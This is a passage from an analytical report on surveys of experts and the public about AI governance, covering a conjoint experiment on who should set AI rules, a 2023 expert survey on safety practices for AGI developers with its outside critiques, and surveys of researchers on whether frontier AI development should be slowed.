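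The study also asked panellists to pick the three most important of ten possible gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation. Twelve of 22 picked the concentration of power in the largest US-based companies. Ten picked the lack of global or intergovernmental bodies, without which, in the questionnaire's words, national or regional efforts "will ultimately be insufficient". Only three picked overly strict regulation. Because panellists could pick only three gaps, this is better evidence of a real wish for global institutions than a high rating would be.

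In the second round, nineteen panellists rated how important five forums could be for global cooperation on AI, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

| Forum | Average |
|---|---|
| Cooperation on technical standards | 3.63 |
| International agreements and treaties | 3.58 |
| New scientific body (an "IPCC" or "CERN" for AI) | 3.42 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 3.37 |
| Broad cooperation through the UN | 2.79 |

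The top four are too close to rank. The UN's last place is more convincing, although 19 people is a very small group. It is also a little surprising, because 86% of the first-round panel had considered robust global governance through treaties or international bodies desirable by 2030, and the questionnaire had given the UN as its example. Specialists can favour global governance and still have little faith in the UN to provide it. Ojanen and colleagues attribute the low score to doubts about whether the UN system is effective or fast enough. The machine learning researchers who gave the UN fairly high trust scores in 2019 were rating its motives, so the two results don't conflict.

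Panellists were split on treaties, which 58% rated important and 26% unimportant. The question's examples included both the Council of Europe, which has produced a binding AI convention, and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which relies on a voluntary code. Some panellists may therefore have been rating binding agreements and others voluntary ones.

The think tank Rethink Priorities ran a larger survey of specialists, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, in October and November 2022. It invited 229 people with knowledge of "longtermist" AI governance, which focuses on AI's effects on humanity's long-term future, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals and described their "theory of victory", the overall plan by which humanity might manage transformative AI well. They rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between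 goals as they would when dividing up a limited budget.

Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results only on request and under a policy on further sharing, so claims about what these specialists favoured are hard to check publicly. The survey closed just before or around the release of ChatGPT. A member of the team later acknowledged that events since then had "majorly changed the landscape" and that readers might notice odd omissions.

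### How a conjoint experiment separates a package

Choices and rankings are both hard to interpret when each option combines several features. The EU's AI Act puts safety first, relies on public authorities and covers many countries, while the American approach leans towards innovation, companies and national rules. Someone who prefers the EU's Act might care about only one of these differences, but comparing the two can't show which, because they differ in all three ways at once.

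A conjoint experiment solves this by taking the packages apart and reassembling them at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg did this with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. The experiment had four steps:

1. They described every proposal by three features with two versions each: its purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who develops the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and the level (national or international). This gives eight possible proposals.
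2. Each respondent saw two of the eight side by side. The software drew them at random but never showed two identical ones.
3. The respondent chose one, and also rated both from 1 to 7. Everyone did this nine times, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.
4. Lundgren and Tallberg compared how often people chose the proposals with a given feature and those without it.

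Because the features of each proposal were drawn at random, international proposals had safety as their goal and involved technology firms as often, on average, as national ones did. If people still chose the international proposals more often, the international level itself must have been the reason.

With all countries and subjects combined, the chance that a respondent chose a proposal was approximately:

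43.7% + 12.5 points if it aimed at safety − 2.9 points if technology firms wrote the rules + 2.9 points if it was international

The starting figure is 43.7%, for a national, government-run proposal to promote innovation. Making the proposal international raises the figure to about 47%, while keeping it national but aiming it at safety raises it to 56%. An international, government-run proposal aimed at safety reaches 59%, and a proposal with none of these three features gets 41%. People's preference for safety was therefore about four times as strong as their preference for international rules. Many who like the EU's package may like it for its emphasis on safety and not mind much how many countries it covers.

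The 2.9 points slightly understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals were at the same level, so level could not affect the choice. After correcting for this, respondents choosing between a national and an international proposal picked the international one about 53% of the time. They chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time.

The overall average hides large differences between countries. The table gives the change in a proposal's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

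| Country | International rather than national | Safety rather than innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0 |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3 |

The public in the two leading AI powers was the least interested in international rules. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Making rules international also added more points for AI in warfare (5.0) than for AI in the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6).

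In the same study, ratings alone would have missed preferences that appeared when respondents chose between two proposals. Even the less popular version of each feature scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and making a proposal international raised its average rating by only 0.06 points. Chinese respondents rated everything higher than people elsewhere did, probably because of how they use rating scales. A choice between two proposals removes that problem because respondents can't choose both.

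The professors' poll was limited because respondents could not choose both national and international rules. It described international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries" and did not mention an agency, inspections or penalties. The results therefore show where respondents wanted rules to be made, but provide little evidence of demand for a global regulator.

### Experiments on elites

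Lundgren and Tallberg compare "elite" respondents with others, but they define elites by social position, not by expertise in AI or governance. Their 1,632 elite respondents all had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. The effect of a safety purpose on their choices was 8.5 points weaker than for people with none of these characteristics, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules.

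There is still little research on people closer to power. *Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance* (2026), a conference paper, uses a conjoint experiment to compare South Korean public servants with ordinary citizens. It appears to be the nearest equivalent, but its public summary gives no results. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, but it examines what makes servicemembers trust AI in strategic decisions, not who should govern AI. There appears to be no comparable experiment on AI researchers or AI company staff.

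Small expert samples are one obstacle. With 2,012 respondents in the US, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure the effect of international rules to within about 1.3 points. If Generation Lab's 213 professors had each judged nine pairs, the margin would have been about 4 points. An experiment of that size would easily detect a preference for safety as strong as the public's, but would probably miss a 3-point preference for international rules. Showing each professor more pairs would help until the survey became so long that busy respondents quit.

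## Agreement: which safety practices experts say AGI developers should follow

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. On average, respondents agreed with each one. The term "AGI labs" covered organisations that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and companies doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta.

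### The experts and the statements

The team first chose sectors (AGI laboratories, academia, civil society and a mixed group that included government), then organisations within them, then experts within each organisation. Finally, they added individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Of the 92 people invited, 51 (55%) responded between 26 April and 8 May.

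Half the respondents (25) worked at a laboratory. Answers were anonymous, but 33 people let the team publish their names. Twelve of those gave a laboratory as their affiliation, and 11 of the 12 worked at Google DeepMind. The laboratory responses could therefore largely reflect the views of staff at one company, although the unnamed laboratory staff may have come from a wider mix of employers. The published list also includes Stuart Russell and Toby Ord, who had both written books warning about advanced AI.

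The statements came from practices that laboratories already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional, so the number of responses per statement ranges from 36 to 51. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the team left "I don't know" answers out of the averages.

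The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the survey, or about 15 seconds per statement. Three days before the survey closed, the research team held a workshop for the people invited to take it and reminded them to respond. Some respondents may therefore have discussed the subject with the team before answering.

### What they agreed on

The average score across all statements was 1.39. For a typical statement, 85% of respondents agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed. These are the five practices that the paper highlights:

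| Practice | What it involves | Strongly agreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Identifying and evaluating a powerful model's risks before release | 92% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, for example, aid misuse or manipulate people | 86% | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | Paying an outside organisation to examine a model before release | 84% | 1.80 |
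| Safety restrictions | Limiting who can use a released model, how they use it, and whether it can access the internet | 82% | 1.80 |
| Red teaming | Paying outsiders to attack a model before release, to find its weaknesses | 82% | 1.76 |

Each of the five practices had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents (98%), including those who only "somewhat" agreed. The one remaining answer was "I don't know" for dangerous capability evaluations, neutral for risk assessment and safety restrictions, and disagreement for audits and red teaming. The 41 invitees who didn't respond might have answered differently.

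Support was weaker for the statements in the next table.

| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Don't know | Average score | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other laboratories before releasing a powerful model | 42% | 13% | 16% | 0.44 | 38 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 57% | 16% | 11% | 0.64 | 37 |
| Let researchers from other laboratories scrutinise models before release | 59% | 15% | 18% | 0.72 | 39 |
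| Notify people whom a model will harm before releasing it | 56% | 6% | 22% | 0.89 | 36 |
| Notify a state actor before releasing a powerful model | 73% | 10% | 6% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 57% | 6% | 25% | 1.00 | 51 |

Enterprise risk management, managing all of an organisation's risks under one system, had the highest share of "don't know" answers. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not recognise the term or the two frameworks given as examples. Among the 38 people who had an opinion, 76% agreed, so its low ranking mostly reflects unfamiliarity. Counting only those with an opinion raises agreement on notifying other laboratories to just 50%.

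Some practices probably scored low because they would cost companies money. A company that avoids big jumps in capability, for example, has to hold back its best product. Pausing development also costs money, yet 92% of respondents agreed that laboratories should do it "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Each respondent could decide what "sufficiently" meant, which made the statement much easier to accept.

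### Did laboratory staff agree more?

Schuett and colleagues report a higher average agreement score among laboratory staff (1.54) than among academics (1.16) or civil society (1.36). They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. Laboratory staff may also have given higher scores because they recognised practices their employers already followed. The team picked people with a record in AGI safety and governance, so the laboratory staff's scores are weak evidence of what the companies' product managers or investors think.

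However, the gap itself is doubtful. The test statistic is a count of pairs with one member from each group, so with 25 laboratory staff and 13 academics it cannot exceed 325. The published value is 325,295, so the calculation must have treated each person's 40-odd ratings as if they came from separate people. This makes a difference look much more certain than it is.

The reported averages also don't match the paper's list of scores by sector. A simple average of the list's 50 scores is 1.42 for laboratories, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. There are 13 academics and 13 people from civil society in the text, but 11 of each in the list, so perhaps the team classified people with two affiliations differently in the two analyses. In groups this small, one person who rejected most of the statements could move an average by 0.2. It is safer to conclude that laboratory staff agreed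 with the statements about as much as everyone else did.

### Laboratories and governments

Only three of the 50 statements involve giving information to a government. The table shows the average scores for these three and, for comparison, for the statement on scrutiny by other laboratories.

| Statement | Laboratories | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other laboratories | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
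| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify state actors before releasing powerful models | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other laboratories scrutinise models before release | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Laboratory staff were more willing to show an unreleased model to rival researchers than to tell a government that it was coming. The differences between sectors are not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but a later survey found something similar. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked whether companies should notify an independent public body when a model passes certain danger levels. Private-sector respondents averaged 0.50 and everyone else averaged 1.33. The published figures are all multiples of one twelfth for the private sector and one thirty-third for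 the rest, which suggests that the groups had about 12 and 33 people.

The term "appropriate state actor" was deliberately left open in the 2023 survey. A British respondent may have had a UK regulator in mind, and someone else may have worried about which governments would count. The statement on reporting accidents covered both governments and other laboratories, so its 96% support doesn't show how many respondents wanted governments to receive the reports.

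None of the 50 statements mentions a treaty, an international organisation or cooperation between governments. The closest proposal came from one respondent, who suggested as an extra practice that laboratories report to an international non-governmental organisation committed to human rights and democratic values. Such an organisation would have no authority over governments. The original statements refer to foreign states only as a threat: 97% of respondents agreed that laboratories should protect themselves against state-sponsored or industrial espionage.

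### Two outside evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two anonymous evaluations of the paper in May 2025. Both evaluators rated it highly, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025). Pacchiardi and Reinstein managed the process and disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the reviewer's main worry about the sample is that it had too many safety-minded people. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged that their list of invitees favoured experts they knew. They argued that 92 people was a large part of a small field. That is a fair defence if the survey is meant to describe AGI safety specialists, but it doesn't justify a headline about "AI experts".

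The second evaluator criticised the choice of statements. If the team took practices from laboratories and then asked laboratory staff about them, their agreement is unsurprising. This probably explains some of the support for risk assessment and red teaming, which companies already did, but it explains less of the support for a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. The team found no public sign that any laboratory had either, yet laboratory staff gave them average scores of 1.53 and 1.61, well above the academics' 0.83 and 1.00.

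Another objection is that respondents may agree with a practice in principle but not accept its drawbacks. The first evaluator, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that "significantly delayed product releases". Schuett and colleagues accept that abstract wording probably raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug", because later work could add detail to practices that already had broad support.

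Agreement can depend heavily on the details, though. In this survey, 98% agreed that laboratories should review research for potential harms before publishing it. When Zhang and colleagues spelled out what such a review would involve, 59% of machine learning researchers supported it. The two groups of respondents also differ in many other ways, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

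The second evaluator also thought that Schuett and colleagues went too far in saying their findings suggest laboratories need to improve their risk management. The evaluator is right, because the survey asked experts what laboratories should do and didn't check what laboratories actually do. Schuett and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had already noted in the paper that they did not ask respondents for their reasons, and that some respondents may have taken "should" to mean now and others to mean closer to AGI.

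### When experts compare measures

The managers' post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, calls for a follow-up and points to a complementary 2024 survey. That survey covered systemic risks from general-purpose AI, which are large-scale harms from models that can do many kinds of task. Its 76 experts judged whether 27 measures would work against particular risks and whether they were technically feasible.

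At least 91% thought each measure was feasible, but ratings of effectiveness varied more. Depending on the risk, 70–86% agreed that pre-deployment risk assessments would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that third-party audits would be. Incident reporting combined with sharing security information had the most support, at 70–91%. Experts in both surveys therefore supported the same practices, but they agreed less when judging whether a measure would work against a specific danger.

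The 2025 survey on thresholds is the closest successor to the 2023 study and has the same lead author. A threshold here is a predefined point above which a developer must take extra safety measures. In autumn 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts responded to at least some of the survey's 98 statements. Most invitees belonged to an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and the rest were outside researchers. Only 22% of respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so laboratories had much less weight than in 2023.

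This time respondents rejected some of the statements. They strongly opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics and civil society (1.08). Experts on AI governance evidently don't agree with everything put to them, which is some reassurance about the 2023 results. But the thresholds survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and the paper acknowledges that this may have implied they were.

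The experts also agreed that existing tests of models are too limited to make capability thresholds easy to set and check (1.21), and that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate (1.13). *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranked research areas, also points to a need for better tests. Six of its ten most promising approaches are about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the practice that 98% had endorsed two years earlier.

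Experts also don't necessarily expect safeguards to be enough. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk if current practices continued. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Five of the risks stayed above 10% in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Respondents assessed these mitigations as a package, so the results can't show which ones they thought were useful.

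### What companies and governments have adopted

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These policies set out how a company will test and control its most advanced models. Many include red teaming and dangerous capability evaluations, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but their thresholds and testing frequency differ.

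Outside audits have spread less evenly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It still finds that company frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, and recommends that Google DeepMind establish one and appoint an executive risk officer. At least ten of the 11 named Google DeepMind respondents must have endorsed outside audits of models in 2023, because only one person in the whole survey did not. Staff can support a practice for years without their employer fully adopting it. (Two of the index's panellists, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, also responded to the 2023 survey, so it is not an entirely separate body of opinion.)

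Several practices are now law in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run evaluations, including adversarial tests similar to red teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that they will. This became law even though notifying a state was one of the less popular ideas in 2023, especially among laboratory staff.

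In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the registration that 78% of respondents had supported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

Companies have backed away from pausing more than from any other safety practice. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that continue. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

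### From a good practice to an international rule

In the 2023 survey, 98% of experts wanted third-party audits, but that doesn't mean nearly all of them would support an international agreement to require audits. To support one, experts would have to believe that governments should make audits compulsory, that countries should have the same rules, and that an international body should write or check those rules. They would also have to accept the delays and the loss of confidentiality. The survey didn't include questions on any of these points.

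The best evidence on whether experts want safety practices to be compulsory comes from the thresholds survey, where they agreed that thresholds should be "enforceable" by government authorities (1.46). But the paper acknowledges that the statement was unclear. Some respondents may have meant that a threshold should be precise enough to enforce, and others that a law should enforce it. Enforcement was also a central theme at the 2023 workshop, where participants mentioned binding regulation as one way to put pressure on laboratories. Only 21 invitees attended, however, and the summary doesn't record how many favoured regulation.

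Support for "internationally harmonised" thresholds was a little weaker, averaging 1.14. National regulators could harmonise thresholds by copying one another, without any new institution. The experts also wanted intergovernmental organisations to have a say in setting thresholds (1.19), about as much as they wanted AI companies to (1.12). They preferred that accredited third parties (1.28) check whether a model has passed a threshold, rather than state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). The survey did not offer an international inspectorate as an option.

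An expert could have good reasons to want audits but oppose a treaty that requires them. The tests are immature, and a treaty is harder to amend than a company policy. Workshop participants listed the lack of agreed audit criteria among the main obstacles to establishing best practices. A thorough audit also needs access to confidential information, and a laboratory's head of security might welcome an auditor with clearance from her own government but refuse one who reports to a body that includes a rival state. Many governments may be unable to check compliance yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and finds verification and compliance among the weaker areas.

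The inference can also fail in the other direction, because someone may oppose a practice for their own company but support a rule that imposes it on everyone. Several leading companies now take roughly this position on pausing. They say they would support a pause if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Answers to a question about what "AGI labs should" do don't show whether a respondent holds this view or wants labs to pause regardless of what their competitors do.

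## Pace: whether AI researchers want frontier development slowed

The claim that AI researchers want development slowed could describe any of four opinions: that progress should be slower, that governments and companies should be able to slow it later if necessary, that work on the most capable models should stop now for a limited time, or that certain kinds of AI should be banned. There is decent evidence on how many researchers held the first opinion in 2023, but very little on the other three.

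### Four positions on pace

| Position | What its supporters want | Does it need an international agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | AI to advance less quickly than it does now | Not to begin with, but a lasting worldwide slowdown probably does |
| Conditional option to slow | The means to slow down later, if a serious danger appears | Not to develop the tools, but yes to use them across the frontier |
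| Pause now | Training of the most capable models to stop for a time | Yes, if it is to cover all the leading developers |
| Ban | Certain systems never to be built, or not until strict conditions are met | Yes, and one with wide membership and no end date |

A single government could slow AI down, at least for a while. Given the US share of the world's AI computing power, a US law could have a large effect without anyone else's consent. But developers in other countries would keep developing AI, and the pressure to repeal the law would grow as they caught up.

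People who want the option to slow AI development if necessary don't necessarily want it slowed today. The company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, for example, asked for tools that would give society "the option to buy time". A government can fund research on such tools on its own, but using them is harder because a company or country that slows down will want proof that its rivals are slowing down too.

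The agreement could be between researchers rather than governments. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from 2026, proposes that researchers at the leading companies pledge to walk out together once an agreed condition is met. Its provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it raises the question of whether Western researchers would still take part if the Chinese companies were left out. The plan includes a survey of researchers, which could be useful in itself because neither of the two published pace questions discussed below covers whether researchers would stop work if others did.

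A pause has an end, or at least a condition for ending it. The best-known proposal for one, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for at least six months. A ban lasts indefinitely, so it would also have to bind countries that can't build the most advanced systems today but may be able to later. Getting companies and countries to accept even a slowdown could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to one expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

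The four positions don't form a simple scale from mild to extreme, so the number of people who hold one is a poor guide to the number who hold another. A researcher who supports a six-month pause may want rapid progress afterwards, and one who wants superintelligence banned may want medical AI to advance faster. Someone who is happy with the current speed may still want a way to halt development in an emergency.

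### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the best-documented survey on the first position. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, 18,459 of which worked. When the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had responded, or 15% of those with a working address.

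The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered every participant $50 or an equivalent reward. They had first tested the payment on a small group, which responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid group. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. If industry researchers want faster development than academics do, which seems plausible, the survey slightly overstated support for slowing down.

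These are the answers to the question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic for humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35% preferred slower progress and about 38% preferred faster progress. (The table's figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The median respondent was content with the current speed, and four in five chose that answer or one of the two next to it. Because neither slower nor faster progress had majority support, campaigners on either side could truthfully report that most researchers did not share the other side's preference.

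The small lead for "faster" may not be real. Grace (2025) says in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that most questions went to a random 5–50% of respondents. Even if half of all respondents (about 1,390 people) answered this one, a gap of under four points could easily be due to chance. It is safer to say the researchers were evenly divided.

The question had no "stop" option. Respondents who wanted a five-year halt would have had to pick "much slower" or "other", and only 29 people picked "other" (the percentages exclude them). Support for a long pause among these researchers was therefore probably very low in 2023. The question is much less informative about support for a short pause, because someone who wanted a six-month halt followed by normal progress could reasonably have answered "somewhat slower" or even "current speed".

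The question was also about optimism, not policy. Someone who preferred slower progress might still oppose a law to slow it, perhaps because they expect governments to enforce it badly. The question excluded that problem by assuming an equal change in pace for all projects.

In the same survey, 70% of those who answered a question on AI safety research thought society should give it a higher priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress. If the two results describe the same population, at least a third of these researchers wanted more safety work without wanting AI to slow down. Concern about risk is therefore weak evidence that a researcher wants slower progress.

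Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both have funded work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Critics have suggested that this could bias the results. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please any particular funder, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The results on pace give little support to the critics' suspicion, because they did not show that researchers wanted to slow AI down, as such funders might have hoped.

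The survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. Researchers' views of AI were already changing quickly when it was conducted. In 2022, they had collectively put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047. Their views on how fast AI should be developed may well have changed since then too, so the 2023 result is best treated as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

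### The University College London survey of 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the University College London (UCL) survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024, though it is often called a 2025 survey because its results first came out that year. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. The rest presumably chose the neutral answer or gave none.

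The four in ten who disagreed with the UCL survey's statement are a larger share than the 35% who wanted slower progress in 2023, but the statement was much easier to reject. Someone who liked the current speed, or wanted AI to go only a little faster, could also disagree with "as quickly as possible". The UCL result is therefore a rough upper limit on how many of these respondents wanted AI slowed, and the true figure could be much lower.

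Most respondents who opposed developing AI as fast as possible did not think its risks outweighed its benefits. Tech Brew reports that only 9% of all respondents thought so, which means that about three in ten must have opposed maximum speed without holding that view. When asked an open question about their greatest worry, only 1.6% gave an answer classed as being about speed.

The statement covered all of AI, from tumour detection to autonomous weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents strongly supported government funding for healthcare and education, but much less so for the military. Many of them may want some uses of AI developed quickly and others slowly or not at all. To answer a single question about speed, they had to average these views, and it is hard to know how they did so.

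The sample is larger than that of AI Impacts but probably less representative. The team invited 99,516 authors and offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, whereas Grace puts it at 4%. The first figure seems to include all 7,595 people who started the survey (7.6% of those invited), and the second only the 4,260 in the final dataset (4.3%). Calculated the second way, as a share of all invitations sent, the rate for AI Impacts was about 14%.

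The two surveys also drew on different groups. UCL invited researchers whose papers an online repository lists under AI or one of three related headings. This group included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. AI Impacts invited only people with papers at six selective venues. Someone who uses image recognition to classify galaxies would be much more likely to appear in the UCL sample than in the AI Impacts sample, and might have very different views on the pace of AI from someone who trains language models.

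### Belief that AGI is inevitable

In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI or specify a date, so those who agreed could have expected it within three years or only in the distant future.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, a statistically significant difference. Yet many of them did not want this. At most about 57% could have, even if all of the 29% of researchers who favoured maximum speed also considered AGI inevitable.

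One possible explanation for the link is that people who think AGI will arrive whatever anyone does may see delay as pointless, since it would postpone the benefits without avoiding the dangers. Another is that general enthusiasm for AI could lead researchers to agree both that AGI is coming and that it should come soon. Tech Brew reports that those who believed AGI was coming were also more likely to think that AI's benefits exceed its risks.

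However, believers were more likely than disbelievers to name existential risk or alignment as their main concern (5% against 1%), so they were not simply less worried. Somebody who thinks AGI is inevitable and dangerous has a good reason to want more time to prepare. Such people may have been a small minority, or they may have concluded that nobody could secure the extra time. In the second case, a credible international agreement might change their minds.

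Disbelief in AGI doesn't naturally lead to support for an agreement either. Among researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% said hype was their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Someone who thinks companies are exaggerating what AI can do might want them to stop rushing out unreliable products, but would probably see little need for a treaty to restrain superintelligence.

### The survey reported in November 2026

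The strongest recent claim about researchers' views on pace comes from a news article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). It reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If the report is accurate and the sample was good, the finding would be important, because neither of the earlier surveys found a majority for slowing down.

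The survey appears to have no readily available primary source, although one may exist. Its sponsor, sample size, response rate, exact wording and full distribution of answers are unconfirmed. A survey of several thousand conference authors and a poll of people who follow a campaign group could produce the same headline but would deserve very different amounts of trust.

The reported figure also combines support for slowing with support for stopping, so it doesn't show how many researchers want a halt. A hypothetical total of 55% could consist of 50% who want slower progress and 5% who want a halt, or of 20% who want slower progress and 35% who want a halt. "Stopping" is ambiguous too, since it could mean a pause or a permanent ban.

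People do distinguish between these options when a survey offers them separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll of the American public, found that respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Researchers may or may not agree.

Sandle describes the survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners, but it already extended beyond them in 2023. About 35% of the researchers in that year's AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress, although only about 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. A majority in favour of slower progress would be new, but the report of one deserves little weight until the questionnaire and the sample are public.

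### The three wordings side by side

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues | Survey reported by Sandle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2023 | June–July 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Sample | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI papers in an online repository | AI researchers, otherwise unconfirmed |
| Subject | Global AI progress over five years | AI in general | Frontier AI development |
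| What respondents judged | The rate that would make them most optimistic for humanity | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | Unconfirmed |
| Behaviour of rivals | All projects change speed equally | Not specified | Unconfirmed |
| Main result | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster | About 40% against, 29% for | More than half for slowing or stopping |

The figures of 35%, 40% and "more than half" should not be read as a rising trend, because they mix changes in opinion with changes in wording and in the people surveyed. The first is the share who preferred slower progress, the second is the share who rejected maximum speed, and the third combines two answers to an unknown question.

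The first two results are compatible with no change in opinion. If the 2023 respondents had answered the UCL question, the 16% who wanted much faster progress would probably have agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and the 35% who wanted slower progress would have disagreed. The rest, who preferred the current speed or something slightly faster, could have agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Agreement could have been anywhere from 16% to well over 30%, and disagreement 35% or more. UCL found 29% agreement and 40% disagreement, which are within those ranges.

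Even repeating the same question would not fully solve the problem, because "slower" means slower than the current speed, and the current speed changes. A researcher might think that a major new generation of models every 18 months is about right. She would answer "current speed" if generations arrived at that rate, but "much slower" if they began arriving every six months, even though her ideal pace had not changed. A rise in the share who want AI slowed could come entirely from people like her. It would still matter to a government considering a slowdown, but it would not show that researchers had become more cautious.

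Opinion may well have shifted since 2023. AI has advanced a great deal, and company staff have publicly asked for the means to slow it. These three surveys can't show whether opinion has shifted, or by how much.

A later wave of the AI Impacts survey is the best prospect for measuring a trend. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the team had run another wave in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". They were not listed on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026 and do not appear to have come out since. The team keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, so the 2024 wave probably repeated the question on pace. If so, it would allow the first like-for-like comparison, but that comparison would end two years before the survey reported in November 2026.

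## Signatures: what AI company staff have asked for

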